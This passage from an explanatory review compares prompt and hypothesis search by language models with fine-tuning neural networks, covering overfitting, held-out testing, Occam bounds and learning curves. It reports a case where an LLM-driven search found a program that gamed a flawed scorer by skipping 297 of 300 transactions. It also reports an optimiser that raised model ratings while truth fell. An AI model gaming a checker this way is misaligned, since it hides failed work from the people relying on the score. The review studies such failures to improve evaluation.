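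Ten passes through the same 30 questions did not make the prompts overfit, and training on consistently wrong answers did not make them reproduce those answers. A neural network trained this way would normally memorise both the questions and the wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues think the prompt rewrites mostly add general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep answers short, and rarely anything from a particular question.

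One very successful prompt for the logic puzzles came from a mistake. Sometimes these puzzles don't contain enough information to tell whether a person is lying, and the right answer is "unknown". A language model acting as critic missed such a case and wrote that the puzzle had a definite answer. The next prompt included the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, which raised the score because Claude had been answering "unknown" too often.

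They also varied the number of rewrites at each step. Writing five and keeping the best gave a clear improvement over accepting every rewrite, while writing one and keeping it only if it scored better on validation questions did not. In that setting, the gain seems to have come from having more rewrites to choose from rather than from rejecting bad ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Even the comparisons with 30 runs per method could reliably detect only large effects, and those with five runs would usually miss a large one. Rewriting from feedback also beat asking Claude to improve the prompt without any data, on both the arithmetic and the logic puzzles, so the errors helped somewhat, even if they didn't act like a gradient.

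A more direct test is to give refinement and repeated sampling the same budget. Most such tests involve searching for programs, which are easier to score than sentences. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a complex evolutionary system, on four problems, and a simple method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs matched or beat it on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so individual wins mean little, but ShinkaEvolve's added complexity gave it no obvious advantage.

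Comparisons between search methods also depend on how the budget is measured. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, so it is much longer than a prompt that only describes the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) calculated that one evolutionary proposal uses about as many tokens as six independent samples. They compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using equal token budgets and removing programs that cheated. Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons and by 23–28% in the other three.

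All three large leads were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good solution kept producing better ones. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of proposals reduced the average lead from 9% to 7%, a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison, while evolution was still gaining.

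Other experiments favour refinement more clearly. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program found so far and repeatedly asked a model to edit it. With the same number of model outputs, this beat repeatedly editing the original program on two of three mathematical problems and made no significant difference on the third. They ran each method three times per problem.

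Yang and Zhan Shi made the comparison mostly with prompts, which are closer to hypotheses in words. Each search tested the starting prompt and up to seven rewrites. One version always rewrote the starting prompt, and the other rewrote the best prompt so far. Rewriting the best prompt scored 23.8 points higher on average over seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, and 22.2 points higher over five tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. It still scored 15.7 points higher when it was limited to four errors per round and the other version got a summary of all the errors, with the correct answers.

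They acknowledge that their tasks favour searches that accumulate rules. When a prompt needs 12 category names, refinement can add a few per round, while a search that starts over has to get them all into one rewrite. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since repeated sampling does well when the proposer can write a good answer in one attempt, and refinement when the answer has many parts that can only be learned from the data.

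If errors matter, the choice of which errors the proposer reads should matter too. *AdaGEPA* (2026) modifies GEPA by replacing at most one example in each batch with one that exposes a known weakness. It reports higher average validation scores than GEPA on six benchmarks, though the search also uses validation scores to choose its winner.

### The winner's score

Suppose you have 60 worthless hypotheses, each right half the time, and test each on 100 examples. The number of right answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½), which is 5. The highest of 60 independent results will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected accuracy is

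50 + 2.3 × 5 ≈ 62%.

The chance that at least one hypothesis reaches 60% by luck is about 82%. Real hypotheses are often similar and tend to get lucky on the same examples, so the best score is less inflated. Using more examples also reduces the inflation, and with 1,000 per hypothesis the best score is expected to be only about 54%.

A good hypothesis can also score below a worthless one by luck. If one of the 60 has a true accuracy of 60% and the other 59 are worthless, the good one will come first only about four times in ten.

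The usual correction is to set some examples aside before the search and test only the winner on them. A worthless winner will score 50% on average on 100 of these examples, because they played no part in choosing it. The standard error is five points, so a score of 55% would be weak evidence that the winner works. Reusing the set-aside examples can also inflate the reported score. If someone tests ten worthless winners on the same 100 examples and reports the best score, it will be about 58% on average.

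*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test gains in real prompt searches. In 17 runs that returned a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on the test examples. These searches had at most three rounds, so there was little opportunity to select a prompt that scored well by luck, but the validation examples also supplied feedback. The danger of using the same examples for feedback and evaluation was much clearer when Mitra and Mahmud deliberately used test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the search didn't see them.

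Testing every candidate on a large set is expensive. Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing all of them on a small set, then retesting the top 20% on a larger one. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every candidate on the larger set. They developed this approach after searching for the best way to combine several model calls on competition mathematics. The top-scoring methods from that search scored lower when retested, and on new questions they all did worse than taking the most common of several answers.

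Testing on held-out examples corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if the scorer itself is wrong. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to schedule 300 database transactions quickly. The highest-scoring program did five times as well as the baseline because it scheduled three transactions and skipped the other 297. The scorer never checked that the schedule was complete, so the program would have done just as well on new transactions. Only two of the 40 runs of the method that produced this program used the trick. But a larger search is more likely to find a flaw of this kind, and selecting the highest score then selects the program that exploits it.

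Yang and Shi (2026) could check for this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* because they knew which hypotheses were true. The hypotheses were about neural network design, for example that a certain change helps more when another component is present. Researchers had already trained and measured every network in the two collections Yang and Shi used. For one collection, only 198 of the 1,740 possible hypotheses were true.

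They compared asking Claude Sonnet for ten claims with asking it for 30 and then having it choose ten. The second method raised the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. Their main measure, though, was whether the claims were truer than other models expected:

R = Σ (T − π).

Each claim adds T − π to R, where T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and π is the calibrated probability that a panel of other models gave to the claim being true. For example, if π is 0.3, a true claim adds 0.7 and a false one subtracts 0.3. Selection raised R by 1.77 per run.

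Yang and Shi picked this method as the winner from 19 evaluations, so its apparent advantage could have been partly luck. To check, they registered their prediction and confirmed it with new runs. The improvement still came mostly from about ten recurring claims, and accounting for this widens the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30.

They also had a program optimise the instructions for writing claims, using a language model's ratings of novelty and quality as the score. They tested only one optimised set of instructions, but the ratings rose for all three models that wrote claims, on both collections, while the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. A hypothesis search that uses a language model's ratings as its score could go wrong in the same way, and new data rated by the same model wouldn't reveal the problem.

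### Many rules in one text

If a hypothesis is one sentence, any change in the score comes from that sentence. A hypothesis with 20 rules is harder to fix, because a wrong prediction could come from any of the rules or from a conflict between two of them. Working out which part caused an error is called *credit assignment*, and gradient descent does it automatically for a network's weights.

If the text has 20 rules, you could delete each one in turn and test what remains. That takes 20 tests, or 2,000 interpreter calls if each test uses 100 examples. Deleting each pair of rules takes another 190 tests, and testing every combination would take more than a million.

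Melcer and colleagues tested the eight sections of their successful logic-puzzle prompt by removing each one in turn, then trying each one alone. Only the section that discouraged answering "unknown" clearly mattered. The search had kept the other seven because it scored only the whole prompt.

Rewriting a long text can also break things that worked. Mitra and Mahmud counted how many test answers each optimised prompt corrected and how many it made wrong. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini corrected 31 answers but got 23 others wrong that had been right, for a net gain of eight. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, 13 to 17 answers switched between right and wrong, for a net change of one.

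In an exploratory test on one benchmark, the proposer was told which questions its last edit had fixed or broken. This reduced the number of changed answers by about 40% on the examples used for feedback but didn't improve test accuracy, so this information isn't always enough. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) instead has the model mark the words responsible for the errors and then edit only those words. This narrows the search, but the model may mark the wrong words.

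Long searches also repeat earlier attempts. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added during evolutionary searches over programs were identical to lines deleted earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. One suggested remedy is to show the proposer what earlier edits removed.

Length is less of a problem when the rules are independent. In Yang and Zhan Shi's tasks, the prompt needed rules for six to 12 categories of input, and most rules affected only their own category. Once the prompt handled a category, examples from that category dropped off the list of errors and made room for others. The version of the search that read a summary of all the errors led by 17.3 points in the second round, but the version that read four errors at a time had caught up by the fourth round.

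A short search can fail when there are too many facts to find, even if the facts are independent. An early version of the banking task had 20 categories instead of the final 12, and no search scored above 15% within eight evaluations. This was only a preliminary trial, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of categories.

HypoBench varied the complexity of the rules more systematically and found that HypoGeniC recovered much less of a deep decision tree than of a rule about one feature. In a deep tree, a correct test may not improve predictions until the tests below it are also correct, so a search that keeps only immediate improvements may discard it.

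## Accuracy and number of examples compared with neural networks

A search that can't build a deep decision tree may still be more accurate than a neural network when there are only 50 labels, because the language model already has knowledge that the network would have to learn from the labels. The published experiments don't clearly show how often this happens, because most of them gave one of the two methods an advantage.

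### What a fair comparison needs

The hypothesis search and the neural network should get the same labelled examples, including any used to choose between candidates. A search that generates rules from 100 examples and uses another 100 to choose the best rule has used 200 labels.

The network should also start with comparable pretraining, and both methods need tuning. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 9B on about 150 examples for each of 23 reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 69.7% when they chose the learning rate and number of training passes separately for each task, and 60.2% when they used the same settings for every task. A text method that beats a network by nine points may therefore have done so only because the network's settings were poorly chosen. Prompts also need tuning, and *Optimization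 before Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparing models with unoptimised prompts can be misleading.

A comparison of computation should include both learning and use. Applying 20 written descriptions to a new text may take 20 calls to a large model, while a small fine-tuned network needs one pass, which takes little compute. The test data should also be new to the language model, which may have read a public dataset and its answers during pretraining.

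### Why a short text may need few examples

If you write down one hypothesis before seeing any data and then test it on n independent examples, the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. A search uses the data to pick its hypothesis, so its guarantee must cover every hypothesis it could have picked.

The *Occam bound* provides one by dividing up the allowed chance of failure, δ. Each hypothesis h gets a share δ × P(h), where P(h) is its prior probability. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

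true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all hypotheses at once, however many the search tried.

A language model can supply the prior by giving each token in a sentence a probability. If the average negative log probability per token is 3 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 20, the total for a 20-token sentence is 60 nats. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the margin added to the training error is √(63/400), or about 0.40, with 200 examples, and √(63/2,000), or about 0.18, with 1,000.

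| Text | Cost in nats | Margin, n = 200 | Margin, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, language-model prior | 15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 20 tokens, language-model prior | 60 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 20 tokens, all 50,000 possible tokens equally likely | 216 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 500 tokens, language-model prior | 1,500 | 1.94 | 0.87 |

A 20-token rule with 10% training error on 200 examples is guaranteed an error of at most about 50%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. With 1,000 examples, the limit falls to 28%. If the rule makes no training errors, a tighter version of the bound drops the square root and the factor of 2, and guarantees an error below 32% with 200 examples and 6.3% with 1,000. A page-long prompt gets no useful guarantee with either number of examples.

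The bound holds only if the prior is fixed before anyone sees the data, so the model that supplies P(h) can't have the examples in its prompt, although the proposer can. The interpreter must be fixed too, and it must not have been trained on the examples, or it could give memorized answers regardless of the hypothesis. The examples must also come from the same source as the future cases, so the bound doesn't cover cases from elsewhere, such as huskies on grass.

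Testing rules on held-out examples often gives a better guarantee with less work. If a proposer writes five rules from one set of examples and the program tests them on 100 other examples, the margin is √((ln 5 + ln 20)/200), or about 0.15.

### Bounds for real prompts

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies bounds of this kind to CLIP, a network that matches images with sentences. Each class has a prompt, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose prompt best matches the image. The search builds each prompt one token at a time, choosing the token that most improves training accuracy. LLaMA-7B, a language model that doesn't see the images, supplies the prior.

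| Dataset and prompts | Training error | Test error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet, written by people | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% |

These guarantees are tight for deep learning, where many bounds on error exceed 100%. Unlike a conventional network, the prompts also couldn't fit random labels. When Akinwande and colleagues randomised some of the labels, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether CLIP was trained on these datasets, so the guarantees may not be formally valid. The prompts aren't good examples of readable hypotheses either, since adding the language model's preferences to the search barely made them more coherent.

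The guarantees get much weaker with 20 images per class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the searched prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a guaranteed error of 63%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, predicted better despite having no useful guarantee against overfitting, with a test error of 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, the prompts had an error of 36.7% and the probe 19.8%. The prompts made more than three times as many mistakes as the probe on CIFAR-10, though Akinwande and colleagues call the probe "slightly" more accurate.

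The prompts people had written for CIFAR-10 had an error of 4.0%, nearly as low as the probe's. Searching with 200 images therefore produced worse prompts than people had written, although those people may have tried several versions.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) looked for better error bounds with only 150 to 300 examples of a hate speech recognition task, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the interpreter. When the language model supplying the prior had no information about the task, the best bound guaranteed an error of at most 88%. Telling it beforehand that the text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech lowered this to 47%. The test error was 11%, far below even the better bound.

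The prompt behind the 47% guarantee was "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity penalty of 17 nats. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question with a penalty of 83 nats. The longer question had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). This pattern is consistent with overfitting, although the difference in test error could be due to chance. Madras and colleagues also tried a prior learned from earlier prompts. Learning a prior from data is valid if the error count excludes those examples or the bound accounts for them.

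### Learning curves for prompts and weights

A bound gives only the worst case, but Bornschein and colleagues measured how accuracy grows in practice, using between 3 and 150 examples per task. They compared fine-tuning, putting examples in the prompt, and a combination that fine-tunes the model on prompts containing examples. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 tasks.

| Model | Examples | Fine-tuning | Examples in the prompt | Combination |
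|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 27.3% | 37.2% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | About 150 | 50.7% | 37.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 52.8% | 57.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | About 150 | 69.7% | 56.6% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 30 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | About 150 | 72.6% | 64.2% | 81.8% |

Bornschein and colleagues report that methods based on fine-tuning, including fine-tuning combined with prompting, often beat prompting alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples. On average, plain fine-tuning was still behind prompting at 30 examples but clearly ahead at 150, by which point prompting had stopped improving.

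Other estimates of the crossover vary. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) found that small tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match large general ones, and two to three times as many after allowing for variation between runs. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning was ahead by more than 30 points with five examples.

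Some of that early gain may come from learning how to format an answer. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), before fine-tuning, at least 75% of examples led a model with 0.8 billion parameters to give output that a program couldn't read. Such a model can improve a great deal by learning the format, without learning anything about the subject.

How accuracy changes with the number of examples also depends on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. On some tasks, accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples. On others, it hardly changed until the training set passed a certain size, then rose sharply. An average crossover of 100 labels is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

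These prompting curves measure how well a model predicts from examples in its prompt, not from a stated rule. A model with 150 examples in its prompt has to find the pattern again for each new input, while a hypothesis can state a pattern found in any number of examples. On Xiao and colleagues' four-digit lists, prompting with the written rule worked better than prompting with the examples it came from. So the flat prompting curve doesn't show that rules stop improving at 30 examples.

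But other evidence suggests that searches over text make poor use of extra data. HypoGeniC's accuracy sometimes peaked at 25 or 100 examples. The search used in *Optimization before Evaluation* takes three steps of five examples per pass, so it learns from at most 15 examples in each pass, however many are available. *p1* (2026) reports that, on a varied set of reasoning questions, GEPA stayed close to the starting model's accuracy, as did a prompt writer trained by reinforcement learning on the full set. Training the prompt writer on a small, selected subset worked better, although training it on a single question led to overfitting.

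A stated rule can also help fine-tuning. Bornschein and colleagues reversed the labels of a navigation task and added a sentence to every example saying that the answers were flipped. Both fine-tuning methods did significantly better with this sentence than without it.

### Programs from 200 labels

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. A language model reads 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs, and the method keeps the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. The hypotheses are therefore code rather than English.

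In one task, each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether ten hidden positions contain an even number of ones. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. Specifying one choice takes only about 30 nats, so a learner that could search all of them would need few examples. The task is much harder for gradient descent because getting nine of the ten positions right predicts the label no better than getting none right. Singhal and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of gradient descent with fixed numerical precision, the number of fresh examples needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of choices. That square root is about 4 million here, though the theorem leaves out constant factors.

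GPT-5-Thinking, with tools for running code, found the rule and scored 100%. The best fine-tuned network, with one to two billion parameters, scored 50.7%. A smaller network trained from scratch on 100,000 examples fitted them all perfectly but also scored 50.7% on new ones.

Parity can be easy for a network to learn when the training labels include the intermediate answers. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 27B to give the parity after each digit, and after about 100 examples it got every answer right on strings of 20 digits. Singhal and colleagues' networks were given only the final label.

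GPT-5-Thinking's programs scored 100% on ten of 13 algorithmic tasks. Comparing them with the small networks isn't fair, but another test used GPT-5-Thinking both to search for rules and to train predictors. When it ran AIDE-ML, a system that writes and runs machine-learning code to train ordinary predictors, it scored between 49% and 56% on every task. Searching for a rule instead of training a predictor therefore made a large difference to accuracy.

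The search also took more work than the count of five programs includes, because GPT-5-Thinking could use tools to test and discard ideas before submitting a program. Without tools, it scored 100% on only one task. It also did better when the rule was familiar, scoring 100% at recognising 100-digit primes but 80.6% when the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, a rule that takes only a few more characters to write.

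Singhal and colleagues also tried five tables of data on subjects such as income and diabetes. They multiplied each column by a random number and added another, so that the language model couldn't easily recognise the dataset. The programs averaged 80.7% accuracy. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for small tables, averaged 81.2%.

### The cases side by side

The table below sets these results beside the earlier ones. Unless marked otherwise, the results are accuracies.

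| Task | Labels or trials | Text method | Network | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String editing, Andreas and colleagues | 5 word pairs per task, after 3,000 described tasks | 76% | 59% | Yes. The joint network had the same descriptions |
| CIFAR-10 images, Akinwande and colleagues | 200 | 86.2% | 96.2% | Mostly. Both used CLIP's features, but the prompts weren't proper sentences |
| Five disguised tables, Singhal and colleagues | 200 | 80.7% | 81.2% | Mostly. Both had pretraining, but the search used far more general knowledge |
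| Ten-bit parity, Singhal and colleagues | 200 | 100% | 50.7% | No. The language model was much larger and had tools |
| Chicago hotel reviews, HypoGeniC | 200 | 75.3% | 88.7% | No. The text method had a stronger model and its best settings, and still lost |
| Reviews from new cities, HypoGeniC | 200 | 74.7% | 78.7% | No, for the same reasons |
| News headlines, HypoGeniC | 200 | 63.7% | 49.7% | No. A prompt with three examples already scored 60% |
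| Seven real tasks, new sources, HypoBench | Part of 700 to 1,600 | 78.0% | 77.3% | Partly. Same data, but 72 billion parameters against 8 billion |
| Rating summaries, HypoEval | 30 for text, 200 for the network | 0.56 correlation | 0.57 correlation | No. Labels and model sizes both differed |
| ARC public evaluation puzzles, Li, Hu and colleagues | 400,000 generated problems | 38.0% | 43.0% | Mostly. Same starting model, different computation at test time |
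| HotpotQA, GEPA against GRPO | 6,438 trials against 24,000 | 62.3% | 43.3% | Partly. Same model, but GEPA also received written feedback |

### Familiar data

When the test data come from the same source as the training data, natural-language hypotheses do best on tasks with a short, exact rule that the proposer can generate, such as string editing and parity. They can also outperform neural networks when there are very few labels and the language model's pretraining already covers the subject, as with news headlines, but then it isn't clear that the labels contributed much to the result.

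Networks are more accurate than natural-language hypotheses when the answer depends on many small clues. On hotel reviews and CIFAR-10, 200 examples were enough to make a network with good pretraining clearly more accurate. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, two fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters beat a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol at marking where a text uses particular points of grammar. The comparison didn't include a learned set of written rules, so we don't know how one would have scored.

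Hypothesis search and neural networks scored within a few points of each other on the disguised tables and the ARC puzzles. The tables are probably the better guide to everyday prediction problems, and the results on them give little reason to choose a search for its accuracy alone.

None of these studies compares searching for English rules with fine-tuning the same interpreter across a range of dataset sizes, so we can't say how many labels a network needs to become more accurate than a written rule. That number may be higher for tasks with simple rules. Je and Raffel found that a task tends to need fewer examples when its hard examples all push the network's weights in similar directions. It would be useful to know whether those tasks are also easier to describe in a sentence.

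### Shifted data

Natural-language hypotheses do better relative to neural networks when the test data differ from the training data. In both HypoBench and the hotel reviews, the fine-tuned network had a clear lead on data from familiar sources, but that lead shrank or disappeared on data from new sources.

Singhal and colleagues trained every method on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of up to 100. When the task was to find a pattern or compute the parity of three positions, the exact programs were equally accurate at every length, while the networks' accuracy fell towards 50% on longer strings.

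Expressing a hypothesis in words doesn't guarantee that it will work on different problems. *TRPrompt* (2025) compared several methods of optimising prompts for mathematics, and all of them lost accuracy when the test problems came from a different set. Neural networks can also generalise beyond their training problems. In *Learning from Less* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on easy problems also improved on harder ones. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones alone, although these results come from single runs on artificial tasks.

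The largest gap in the evidence concerns the kind of shift that worried Barnes, where a shortcut works in training and then fails. None of the comparisons in the table had people reject implausible hypotheses before the test, although Christiano's scheme included that step to keep out the snow rule. Speeches from Congress would make a good test. Researchers could learn hypotheses from years with a Republican majority, have a political scientist delete the ones that look like effects of holding the majority, and then use speeches from years with a Democratic majority to compare the remaining hypotheses with a fine-tuned network.
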